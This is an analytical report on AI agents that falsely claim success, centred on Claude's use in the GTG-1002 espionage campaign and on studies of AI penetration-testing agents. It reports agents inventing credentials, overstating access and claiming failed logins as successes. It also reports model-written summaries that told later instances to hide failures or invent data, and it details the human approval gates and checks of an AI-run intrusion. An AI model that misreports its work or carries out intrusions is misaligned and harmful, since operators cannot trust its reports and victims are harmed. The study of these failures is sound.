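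The instructions for these summaries don't encourage the model to record doubt. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the Codex version, which tells the model to be concise and to include progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data. It doesn't require the model to include how certain each item is or where it came from. A model following these instructions could easily drop a phrase such as "not yet tested".

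Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 26,881 entries from the summaries of one widely used system against the tool outputs behind them. About 18 percent had no source. The share was 67.7 percent among planned next steps, but only 3.4 percent among exact identifiers, the category closest to a login. Summarising therefore probably introduces few false credentials. The greater danger is that it preserves those an agent has already invented. Min and Chen count an entry as supported if it appeared in the previous summary, so an invented login that entered one summary would count as supported in the next.

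Later steps act on these entries. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output and three contradicted a tool output.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on whole tasks, using 200 that an agent had solved three times out of three. Partway through each task, another model compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from there. Success fell to 56.7 percent on average, and to 68.5 percent with the best summariser. Among the runs that ended early in failure, 56.7 percent (by coincidence the same figure) followed a summary that presented an unsettled matter as settled. The compression was severe, so milder summaries should do less harm.

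Chu found much lower rates of a narrower error, in which a summary claims a permission the agent does not have. Two small models made it in 0.1 and 1.3 percent of summaries. One summary recorded a manager's approval of a change, though the manager had since withdrawn it. When Chu replaced such sentences with neutral filler and reran the next stage, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs they fell less, from 17 to 11. Chu did not plan the 120-run comparison in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a false entry in a summary can change what an agent does next.

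Repeated summarising makes the losses worse. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each compaction works on the output of the last, so it can only discard more. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss in a chain of handoffs to agents summarising earlier summaries, and reports that writing each new summary from the original record removes that loss.

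By now the example login is listed in a file under "valid credentials". The next session starts from that file, and its plan assumes access to the server. The credentials file omits three warnings from the original session: a file that was cut off, a password that appeared in no tool output, and a test that timed out.

### Error and deception

An agent that reports a false success may be mistaken, or its report may conflict with information it has. Deception in the usual sense also requires an intent to mislead. A session's record can often show the conflict but rarely the intent, so Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by the conflict alone.

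In the example, accepting half a file as the whole is an error. Reporting the login as validated after a timeout contradicts the agent's own record, whatever the reason. The invented password is somewhere in between, because a model can produce one without identifying it as a guess in its reasoning.

Overconfidence accounts for part of the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had a new instance of the same model estimate the chance that each solution was correct. The reviewing instances could read the code but not run it.

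| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These reviewers had no work of their own to defend, so their optimism looks like an error of judgement. Telling them to search for bugs first brought their estimates closer to the truth. For the GPT model, though, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the reviewer had become more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Agents were no better at judging data analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent's estimates of how often a repeat of an analysis would give a stronger result had a correlation with the real frequency of 0.34 when the data contained a genuine effect and 0.18 when it did not.

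*How confessions can keep language models honest* describes another way to separate the two kinds of false claim. OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession", which was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer. The model often admitted to misconduct that the answer had hidden. When it failed to confess, OpenAI found that it was usually confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. So the same model can make both kinds of false claim.

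Some findings are hard to explain as confusion. Chu relays an OpenAI report that some summaries its models wrote during training included instructions for the next instance to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's, and said that better grading lowered the rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with instructions to say things it knew to be false.

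GTG-1002's operators had no reason to give such an instruction, since they needed accurate results. Anthropic's word "hallucination" implies error, and nothing the company has published suggests that Claude misled the operators deliberately. But Anthropic has not explained why it chose the word, and a report of a working login after a failed test could be either an error or deliberate deception.

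The distinction affects whether it helps to ask an agent if it is sure, as the operators apparently did. The question may work when the session's history contradicts the claim. It is less likely to help when the agent accepted incomplete data and its history contains nothing to correct it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have repaired a database. It re-examined its work only after the user reported the same errors again, and then found that its code had been discarding every instruction for creating the missing tables. Their collection of challenged claims includes only cases in which the agent eventually conceded, so it cannot show how often an agent repeats a false claim when questioned.

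## How claimed results were checked during the campaign

GTG-1002's operators used software that tested some of Claude's claims automatically, and at certain points the framework waited for a person to approve the next step. Anthropic mentions these checks mostly in passing, while explaining how little human work the campaign needed.

### Callbacks and login attempts

One of the servers that the operators connected to Claude handled what Anthropic calls callbacks. Claude tested a suspected weakness in a way that would make the target contact a machine the group controlled if the weakness was real. That contact was good evidence because the target had no other reason to make it. This is an *external check*, a test of a claim whose result does not depend on what the agent reports.

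Login attempts similarly tested credentials, but both tests had a weak point because Claude read the results. According to Anthropic, Claude analysed the target's responses to decide whether a weakness was exploitable and wrote the report that the operator saw. Anthropic has not said whether the framework logged callbacks separately. If it did, the operator could have compared them with Claude's report. Otherwise, the operator had only Claude's account.

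An agent can test a credential and still misreport the result. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran an agent system called ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. ARTEMIS tried some default passwords and reported that it had logged in, because the server returned the code for a successful request. The login had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately. Some of the bad credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign could therefore have been ones that Claude had tested.

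A callback shows that the target responded to the attack, but not that the attacker can get in or reach anything useful. For a similar reason, *GreyZone* (2026), which evaluates services that test AI applications by attacking them, does not rely on a service's own report of success. Its checker inspects the application's records through access the attacker lacks. GTG-1002 had no such access to its targets, at least until it was inside them.

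### The approval gates

An *approval gate* is a point at which the framework waits for a human decision. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham listed three: before active exploitation, before the use of harvested credentials, and at the final decision about which data to take. Anthropic reported four to six decision points in its announcement, and CyberScoop counted at least four human checks.

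These counts are probably compatible. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of the systems it had found and tried to break in only after a person had reviewed it. In Anthropic's full report, a person also approves exploitation later, after Claude has developed and tested an attack. Those look like two separate checks, and the credential and data reviews bring the total to four. Extra approvals for especially sensitive systems could account for the rest.

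In July 2026 Rob Bair, Anthropic's head of national security partnerships, called the campaign "fully autonomous" on the CyberWire podcast *AI Security Brief 7.2.26* (2026). This conflicts with Graham's statement to Congress and Klein's to CyberScoop. Bair also dated the publication of Anthropic's report to late September instead of November, so he was probably speaking loosely. Even in the later operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

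Some of the approval gates came later than their names suggest. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation, Claude confirmed through callbacks that its attack worked before it asked for approval, so it had already attacked the target on a small scale. In the example of a database theft, Claude logged in, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded everything to a "local system" and sorted it before an operator approved the final selection. If the local system belonged to the group, the data had already left the victim's network by then. Anthropic writes elsewhere that operators decided on the "scope and retention" of stolen data, and a decision about retention makes most sense for data the group already had.

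It is also unclear which uses of harvested credentials needed human approval. In its overview, Anthropic says operators authorised the use of these credentials to move through a network, which matches Graham's statement. In its account of that phase, it says Claude tested credentials by itself, and people only reviewed them and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is right, Claude could have acted on many of its own claims about credentials before anyone looked at them.

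### What a reviewer could establish in a few minutes

Anthropic published timings for two examples. In the exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the operator reviewed Claude's findings and recommendations, then gave approval.

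Anthropic has not explained how it measured these times. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it presumably measured the gap between Claude's report and the operator's reply. That gap would include time the operator spent on work outside Claude, such as trying a login by hand, but not time spent on any checks after the approval.

In two to ten minutes, a skilled operator can read a short report, check that Claude attacked the right organisation and judge whether the weakness is plausible for that kind of system. The operator may also have time to try one login or search the web for one document, but not to retrace hours of work. Even twenty minutes is far too short to read a database. So in most reviews, the operator was probably judging Claude's report rather than the results themselves.

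How well a reviewer can check claims depends on what the report contains. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a hacking system, tested on a practice network, that attaches "receipts" to its findings, meaning the raw tool output that supports each claim. The system automatically downgraded six findings to "unconfirmed" because the model had written them up without running any tool. A reviewer who has receipts can catch that kind of fabrication in seconds. Receipts help less when the model misread a tool's output, because the reviewer then has to interpret the output again. Anthropic has not said whether the files Claude kept included raw output.

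Reviewers are worst at noticing what a report leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models find flaws in written reasoning, and both found a missing step harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented claim. The invented login described earlier would have been similarly difficult to catch because an operator would have seen only an ordinary username and password.

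Experienced security analysts do similar work when they decide, under time pressure and with incomplete information, whether an alert is a real attack. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data in which they typically recognise 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. If GTG-1002's operators judged Claude's claims equally well, they would have accepted 20 to 30 percent of the false ones. The comparison is loose because analysts can usually consult their own organisation's records, which the operators could not do, while the operators could run new tests against the target.

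Klein's account to The Wall Street Journal also suggests that operators made quick judgements. He described them stepping in at a few "chokepoints" with replies such as "Yes, continue", "Don't continue" and "Claude, are you sure?" An operator could send any of these after only reading a report. Klein also said that Claude's habit of exaggerating its access was "what required the human review", so on his account the operators were there to catch errors as well as make decisions.

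These short reviews are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the operators had to validate "all claimed results" carefully. Perhaps most of the validation came from callbacks and login attempts, or the operators made checks between the gates that the two examples leave out. They may also have validated less than they needed to. The first explanation is the most likely for weaknesses and credentials, because the tests existed and took little effort. There was no such test for the value of stolen data, and the only human check Anthropic describes for it is the review at the end.

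### How Claude could be both competent and wrong

Anthropic's full report describes Claude in two ways that seem to contradict each other. In the account of the six phases, Claude worked out by itself which credentials opened which services and identified valuable intelligence "automatically rather than requiring human analysis". In the summary, Claude made the false claims about credentials and public information.

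Timing could explain part of this, if Claude reported credentials as soon as it found them and learned only when it tested them later that some were useless. Both descriptions would then be true, and the false claims would have been short-lived. But this doesn't fit Graham's statement that Claude reported successes that had not happened, and it doesn't explain why people had to get involved, since the tests would have corrected the errors without them.

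The two descriptions may also come from different attacks. Anthropic took at least some of its examples of independent work from successful intrusions, including one against a technology company whose databases Claude searched. The Wall Street Journal reported Klein's remark about exaggerated access as a description of "some of the hacking attempts", most of which failed. A poorly defended network has real credentials to find, but a well-defended one may yield none, and the framework would still have prompted Claude for results. An agent could easily be reliable in the first case and unreliable in the second.

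The simplest explanation is that "independently" describes who did the work, not how accurate the work was. Anthropic wrote those passages to show how little people directed Claude. An agent can sort a thousand documents by intelligence value without help and still misclassify many of them.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a sceptical article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and took Anthropic's admission to mean that Claude may have invented the information it supposedly stole. That could be true of individual items but is unlikely for the campaign as a whole, because Anthropic's investigators validated a handful of intrusions, and the "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public were real information.

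A mixture of these explanations is enough for credentials, because a failed login eventually exposes a false claim. The claim about intelligence value is harder to defend. Claude ranked the stolen data without human analysis, but someone would have to analyse the data to find out whether the ranking was good, and Anthropic has not said that anyone did.

### Claims that a test can settle

The operators' difficulty varied a great deal with the kind of claim:

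| Claude's claim | Check that does not rely on Claude | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This credential works | Try to log in | Whether the account leads anywhere useful |
| This weakness is exploitable | See whether the target makes contact | Whether the attacker can get in |
| A tool returned this result | Search the tool's raw output | Whether Claude understood the output |
| This document is secret | Search for a public copy | Whether a copy exists somewhere else |
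| This document matters | Ask someone who knows the subject | Whether that person is right |

A script can run the first three checks in seconds, repeatedly and without a skilled person. Searching for a public copy takes longer. For the last check, an expert has to read the document and give an opinion.

Professional security testing has good standards of evidence for access, but not for the value of the documents found. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists what testers normally accept as proof of a break-in, such as a sequence of steps that someone else can repeat, control of a machine, or access to restricted data. Lin and colleagues call the assessment of a security test "inherently subjective", even though the university that owned the network helped them design their scoring. They gave 8 points to a critical weakness, 5 to a serious one and 1 to an informative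 finding, but another team could reasonably have chosen other numbers.

GTG-1002's operators had less information for checking results. They could not ask a victim which of its documents were sensitive, and they may not have known what the intelligence customers wanted. An operator who can judge an exploit cannot necessarily judge a chemical company's research files. Klein did not say whether his estimate of a ten-person team included subject specialists.

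Researchers who build hacking tests avoid most of this problem by choosing goals that a machine can check. *ProtoArena* (2026) does not rely on an agent's own report of success. Software first measures whether the attack had the intended effect, and a language model then reviews the evidence but can't change a failure into a success. *ATOBench* (2026) also instructs its agents not to treat a target's assertion as proof, since a system can give false answers. In the campaign, callbacks and logins could have served as the initial measurement for claims about access. For claims about value there was nothing to measure, so Claude made the first judgement and a person then did a quick review.

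### Asking the same model again

Asking Claude "Are you sure?" is the easiest check, and an operator can do it for any claim. It is useful when it leads Claude to repeat a test, because the new evidence then comes from the target. If Claude only reconsiders what it wrote, the operator just gets another opinion from Claude.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model tends to approve its own work when it reviews it in the same session, with its earlier reasoning still in context. There was no evidence that a second review in that session improved on the first. Reviews were better when a new session of the same model received only the finished work, though the review instructions were also worded differently, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who replied to Claude in the same conversation was using the weaker arrangement.

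Models are also biased towards their own answers. In an experiment in *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged 1,200 answers to questions about medical images. Half the answers were wrong, and the models did not know who had written them. The bias could appear even when a model's own answers were right, but on average it was stronger when they were wrong. Whatever led a model to make a mistake will often lead it to accept the mistake when checking. The experiment did not involve hacking, and the size of the effect may well be different for passwords or stolen files.

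Checking can also introduce errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models check their own answers and correct the ones they rejected. Every checking method it compared made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Stricter checks caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. An operator who questioned a real credential could therefore have led Claude to reject it.

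*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) concludes that a model's check of its own answer can still be a useful signal, depending on the task, the model and the wording of the request. Sometimes a simple calculation from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words works better. An operator would need to know in advance whether self-checking works well for hacking reports, and there was no obvious way to find out except by testing the claims externally.

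A different model would be a better reviewer, but perhaps not by much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Invented passwords are an exception, because two models are very unlikely to invent the same one, and a second model that searched the tool output would find that the password wasn't there. Misjudged documents, such as the staff handbook in the earlier example, are harder to catch because a second model may lack the same background information.

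Lin and colleagues found that invalid findings can get past an automated reviewer. The ARTEMIS system had a separate module that checked whether each finding was relevant and reproducible before submitting it. Two versions of the system submitted 11 findings each, and the researchers rejected two from one version and five from the other. Eight of the ten human professionals in the same study submitted no invalid findings. All ten worked in roughly the same way, using automated tools first and then checking the results by hand.

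## What false claims cost an operation

Anthropic called Claude's false claims "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks" but did not estimate how large the obstacle was. Its size depends mostly on how often an agent's attempts fail, how often it reports those failures as successes, and how much of the checking can be automated. Anthropic has not published these numbers for the 2025 campaign, so every figure in the worked example below is illustrative.

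### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes many attempts at something, such as finding a working login. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *s* the chance that the agent reports a success when it has one, and *f* the chance that it reports a failure as a success. The *precision* of its reports, meaning the share of claimed successes that are real, is then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

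The top of the fraction counts the true claims, and the bottom counts all the claims, true and false.

If *p* = 0.10, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, then in 1,000 attempts the agent succeeds 100 times and reports 95 of those successes. It fails 900 times and reports 180 of those failures as successes. The operator therefore receives 275 claims of success, of which 95 are true, a precision of about 0.35. Precision is this low even though the agent describes 815 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, because it fails much more often than it succeeds.

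Attacks usually need several successes in a row. An intruder might use a login to reach a server, find a database password there, and then open the database. If the agent claims success at each step, and each claim has a 0.35 chance of being true independently of the others, all three are true about 4 percent of the time.

An external check, such as an automatic login attempt, might pass 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. About 90 of the 95 true claims would then pass, along with 9 of the 180 false ones.

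| Illustrative results for 1,000 attempts | No external check | External check |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 95 | 90 |
| False claims | 180 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Chance that three claims in a row are all true | 4% | 75% |
| Human review at ten minutes per claim | 46 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Human review per real result | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |

With the check, the operator loses about five real successes, in addition to the five that the agent never reported. This loss is small compared with the roughly 29 hours of review that the check saves.

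A check this good is plausible in some fields. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined warnings from tools that search program code for errors. It reports that the best method, which combined a language model with conventional code analysis, removed 94 to 98 percent of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. Those checkers could read the code, though, and an attacker usually can't see inside the target.

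The same agent can also look reliable against one target and unreliable against another. If half of its attempts succeed, precision is 0.83 even without a check. If one in a hundred succeeds, precision is 0.05, and the check raises it only to 0.48. An agent's false claims therefore give well-defended organisations some protection, because without a check nearly all the successes it reports against them are false.

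### The operator's time

Ten minutes per claim is the upper end of the review time Anthropic gave for its exploitation example, and careful work may take longer. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that manual validation in industry takes about 20 minutes per warning, over several rounds of review. At that pace, each real result in the worked example would require 58 minutes of human time without the check and 22 minutes with it.

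As long as a person spends ten minutes on every claim, no check can bring the time per real result below ten minutes. To save more time, the operator has to let some claims through unread. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a rule for how many. The operator sets the lowest acceptable chance that everything since the last review is correct, and reviews again before the chance falls below it. With a threshold of 80 percent, a person can review after every 22 claims if the claims are 99 percent reliable, or after every second claim at a precision of 0.91. At a precision of 0.35, even one claim falls below the threshold, so a person has to review them all.

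This is probably the best way to understand Anthropic's remark about autonomy. An agent with low precision can still do a lot of work, but its operators can't leave it unsupervised for more than a step or two.

Operators would also need to know the precision before they could safely stop reading claims, and they can learn it only by checking many of them. Liang similarly says that people have to build trust in agents in general through experience, in proportion to the work.

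### The limit on labour savings

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a computing job can run when only part of it can be split among processors. Liang applies it to people who direct AI agents. If a person keeps a share *h* of the work and the agents do the rest instantly, that person can do at most 1/*h* times as much as before. Anthropic estimated that people kept 10 to 20 percent of the effort in the campaign, so one operator could do at most five to ten times as much.

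Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people is at the top of that range. It holds only if humans did as little as 10 percent of the work and Claude's share took none of the operator's time. Klein also told VentureBeat that Claude "was doing the work of nearly an entire red team", meaning a group that an organisation hires to imitate attackers. VentureBeat adds that a traditional campaign needs "10-15 skilled operators" and attributes the figure to Anthropic's report, which does not contain it.

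Klein's estimate of ten matches the ceiling of ten, but this is weak confirmation, since Anthropic produced both estimates from the same investigation and may have derived one from the other. Wasted work would also lower the ceiling. Suppose people did 10 percent of the work, and half of Claude's work was useless because it followed false leads. A human team would not have needed to do that half. For every 10 hours the operator worked, the group would then have gotten 55 hours of useful work instead of 100, and the gain would fall from ten times to 5.5.

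Automatic checks can reduce the human share of the work. If people kept 20 percent of the effort and all of it was review, the check in the worked example would cut their share to about 8 percent and raise the ceiling from five to about thirteen. But the operators also chose targets and approved major steps, and checking claims automatically doesn't reduce that work. Liang argues that better agents reduce the human effort per task, but that doubling the work still takes about twice the human effort as long as people must supply or check any fixed share of it. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, and an agent that learned as it worked could break the pattern.

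Ten people working by hand may be the wrong comparison, because human hackers already automate much of their work with scripts and scanners. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that tools like Claude clearly offer attackers speed and scale. She questioned whether that was enough for hackers to put up with the limitations of language models instead of using other forms of automation.

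### Costs beyond the operator's time

An agent that treats a false claim as true keeps working on it. In the example, each of the 180 false claims could start a new line of attack, which would produce more attempts and more claims. The computing may cost little. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites running costs of $0.10 to $11.64 for one experimental hacking system, depending on the model, but adds that a few hours with a newer reasoning model can cost thousands of dollars.

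Time may have mattered more to GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks. Any day Claude spent on a login that didn't exist reduced the short time the group had to operate.

A false credential can also expose the operation. When the agent or the framework tries it, the target's server refuses the login and usually records the refusal, and defenders treat a run of refusals as a warning sign. Happe and Cito note that failed attacks can lock accounts or crash servers, which alerts people and also changes the network the agent had mapped. The login test therefore saves the operator time but makes the operation easier to detect. Searching the tools' raw output for the password avoids this problem because it doesn't contact the target, but it catches only invented credentials, not expired ones.

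False claims also cause problems for whoever uses the records next, such as the other teams that Anthropic believes took over some of the group's access. If a file of 50 logins were only as accurate as the unchecked claims in the example, about 33 would be false. With the check, four or five would be. The receiving team would have to either test all 50 again, which would repeat the work and the risk of being noticed, or find the false ones later, when a failed login could expose access the group already had.

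### Why attackers can tolerate errors

Happe and Cito disagree that hallucination is a serious handicap for hackers. They argue that small amounts can even help, because human testers also guess how a system might be insecure and then try out the guess. One of the two has 13 years' experience as a professional penetration tester. They also mention an experiment by Sean Heelan in which OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in the Linux operating system in 8 of 100 runs, which would be good enough for anyone who could recognise the right answer.

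The argument works when the agent treats its guess as unconfirmed. An invented password leads to one refused login if the agent tries it and moves on. It sets the operation back much more if the agent reports it as valid and the framework plans the next day's work around it. Happe and Cito limit their claim to small amounts of hallucination, but Anthropic described Claude's overstatements as frequent.

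Attackers can also have an economic reason to tolerate errors. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats an attacker's choice of targets as a problem of false positives. Attacking a worthwhile target yields a net gain *G*, and attacking any other target loses *C*, the cost of the attack. Attacking everyone is profitable if the share of worthwhile targets is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). When attempts cost almost nothing, as with spam, nearly any success rate is enough to make a profit.

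GTG-1002 broke into about four of its 30 targets. By Herley's rule, attacking all 30 was worthwhile if a success was worth more than 6.5 times the cost of a failure. An intelligence service could easily value access to a government network that highly. By the same rule, following up every claim at a precision of 0.35 is worthwhile if a real result is worth about twice the cost of a false one.

An intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025 shows how little some errors matter. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder, who appeared to use language models throughout, went from stolen credentials to administrator access in eight minutes. The intruder also tried to enter cloud accounts that did not belong to the victim, including two with account numbers made of digits in ascending and descending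 order, which Brucato and Clark consider typical of AI hallucination. Those attempts failed, but the intruder still gained control of 19 identities within the victim's systems. The failed attempts left log entries that Brucato and Clark used as evidence that the intruder relied on AI.

Herley's analysis also shows the limits of this tolerance. An attacker with a limited budget can go broke before the first success. If each attack costs $20 and one target in a thousand is worthwhile, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60 percent chance of finding no worthwhile target. Herley also treats all worthwhile targets as interchangeable. That suits a criminal, who can give up on one company and try another, but a spy whose superiors want a particular ministry's files has to get into that ministry. For such a target, a false report of success can be worse than an accurate report of failure, because the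 operators may stop trying.

Defenders can exploit this by planting plausible false targets that waste an attacker's effort, as Herley suggests. Fake credentials inside a network would work similarly. If they halved the agent's success rate from 10 to 5 percent, precision in the worked example would fall from 0.35 to 0.20, even if the agent were no more likely to report a failed attempt as a success.

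### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Cubing 0.35 assumes that each claim is true or false independently of the others, but real claims are linked. An agent that did get into a server is more likely to be right about what it found there, and if it invented the login, everything it reports from inside the server is also false. With links like these, the chance that all three claims are true is between 4 percent and 35 percent, the chance that a single claim is true. With the external check, the range is 75 to 91 percent.

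Multiplying success rates together can greatly underestimate how often an agent succeeds at the same task repeatedly. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of customer-service tasks on one try and 25 percent on all of eight tries. If each try had been independent and every task equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 percent. Some tasks were evidently easy for the model and others nearly impossible.

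When errors are linked, an operator who finds one invented login in a session can throw out the whole session. But linked errors can also make the external check less reliable, because a server that misleads the agent may also mislead an automatic test, as when the ARTEMIS system mistook a success code for a successful login. The 5 percent of false claims that pass the check could then be the most convincing ones.

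The example also uses one success rate for every step, although agents are better at some kinds of work than others. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths and scored how much of each task the models completed. On programming, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks that would take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

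Researchers also disagree about whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each stretch of work, which is the assumption behind multiplying equal probabilities. He abandoned this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the data could not establish such a fall. The risk would appear to fall even if it stayed constant within each task, provided some tasks were harder than others, because the tasks on which agents work for a long time without failing are mostly the easy ones.

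Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks, published by the evaluation group METR, to separate the two explanations. In one dataset, results for five leading models were evidence against a falling risk. In a later one, the answer depended on how METR had estimated human working time. Both results rest on assumptions that the data cannot test, so it is unclear whether an agent that has completed the early steps of an intrusion deserves more trust in the later ones.

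The example's biggest simplification may be that it applies the external check to every claim. Software can test a login in seconds, but it can't tell whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service. For claims like that, the left-hand column of the table applies, and a person may need far more than ten minutes to decide.

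## Tests that measure false success claims by hacking agents

The worked example used invented rates because Anthropic published none for the 2025 campaign. Researchers have measured some of these rates in tests, where they can compare an agent's report with what happened. The tests count different things, so their percentages are hard to compare, and none reproduces GTG-1002's framework.

### How often reported findings are false

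The university study by Lin and colleagues is the closest match to the campaign because its agents attacked a live network at about the same time and some ran on Claude models. The researchers accepted 69 of the 71 findings that the ten human professionals submitted, and 27 of the agents' 41.

| Who submitted the findings | Model | Findings | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents, five models in turn as supervisor | 11 | 82% |
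| ARTEMIS, single-model version | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, a simpler hacking agent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Ten professionals | none | 71 | 97% |

Claude Code refused the task, although the same Claude model raised no objection inside ARTEMIS.

The study's list of findings includes the seven from ARTEMIS that the researchers rejected. One was a duplicate. Three were claims of access: a default login to a remote-control device, entry to a database through a shared folder, and credentials that supposedly worked on several systems. The other three were reports that outsiders could open certain pages of a web application. The list gives only the findings' titles, but those pages were probably open on purpose or held nothing sensitive. ARTEMIS therefore seems to have made both of the errors that Anthropic described in Claude,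 claiming access it didn't have and presenting public information as a discovery.

The claim about the remote-control device probably refers to the login attempt mentioned earlier, in which ARTEMIS mistook a server's success code for a successful login. ARTEMIS tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but repeating that login would have returned the same code.

Agents also exaggerated the importance of some real findings. The agents and the professionals rated how serious each weakness was, and the researchers then gave their own ratings. Among the accepted findings, the agents rated 6 of 27 too high and 3 too low. The professionals more often rated findings too low, with 17 too low and 7 too high out of more than 60.

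In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues asked the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS to find four specific weaknesses that it had missed. They ran 20 trials of up to two hours each, with hints ranging from detailed to minimal. ARTEMIS found the weakness in eight trials. In four of the 12 failures it submitted nothing, and in the other eight it submitted 21 findings about something else. With the vaguest hints, these findings were minor or impossible to exploit. An agent that reports whatever it has found when it can't find what the operator wanted gives the operator a lot to check for little return.

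The study was too small for tests of statistical significance, and the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. But a different kind of test also produced a substantial share of false findings. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches program code for weaknesses similar to known ones. One of its agents writes test code to check each suspected weakness before the system reports it. The system reported 31 weaknesses, of which 24 were real. This precision of 77 percent was the highest among the tools compared in the paper.

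### False alarms per attempt

*Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) counted attempts instead of findings. Its system writes attack code, runs it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. A simple program searches the output for signs of success. If it finds any, a second language model compares the claim with the logs and accepts or rejects it.

The false positive rate is the number of false alarms at the first stage divided by all attempts, including those that showed no sign of success. It was measured before the review because a false alarm wastes time and computing even if the reviewer catches it. The rates on eight practice machines were 0, 5.6, 6.1, 9.1, 18.8, 32.1, 47.1 and 50 percent.

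Andreucci and Castiglione attribute the highest rates to low numbers of attempts. This explains the 50 percent rate well, since it could be as little as one false alarm in two attempts, but it is a weaker explanation for the 47.1 percent rate, which corresponds to 8 false alarms in 17 attempts. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate were about 6 percent, as it was for the system on two other machines. Some targets evidently produce many more false alarms than others.

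If the other percentages were also calculated from the smallest whole numbers that fit them, the system raised about 27 false alarms in roughly 165 attempts, or about one in six. The worked example assumes a similar rate, with an agent reporting 20 percent of its failures as successes.

A false positive rate of this kind differs from the share of claimed successes that are false, which also depends on the number of real successes. If each run ended with its first real success, the system had eight real successes and about 27 false ones, so about 23 percent of its first-stage successes were real.

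The reviewing model rejected all 27 false alarms, but that is too few cases to show that it is nearly perfect. A reviewer that accepted one false alarm in 20 on average would still reject all 27 about a quarter of the time.

### Invented flags

Many hacking tests plant a *flag*, a secret string that an agent can obtain only by breaking in and submits to prove its success. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran 13 open-source hacking frameworks and two general coding agents on challenges of this type. All used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main experiment and attempted each challenge twice. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 session logs by hand and found that some frameworks had submitted false flags.

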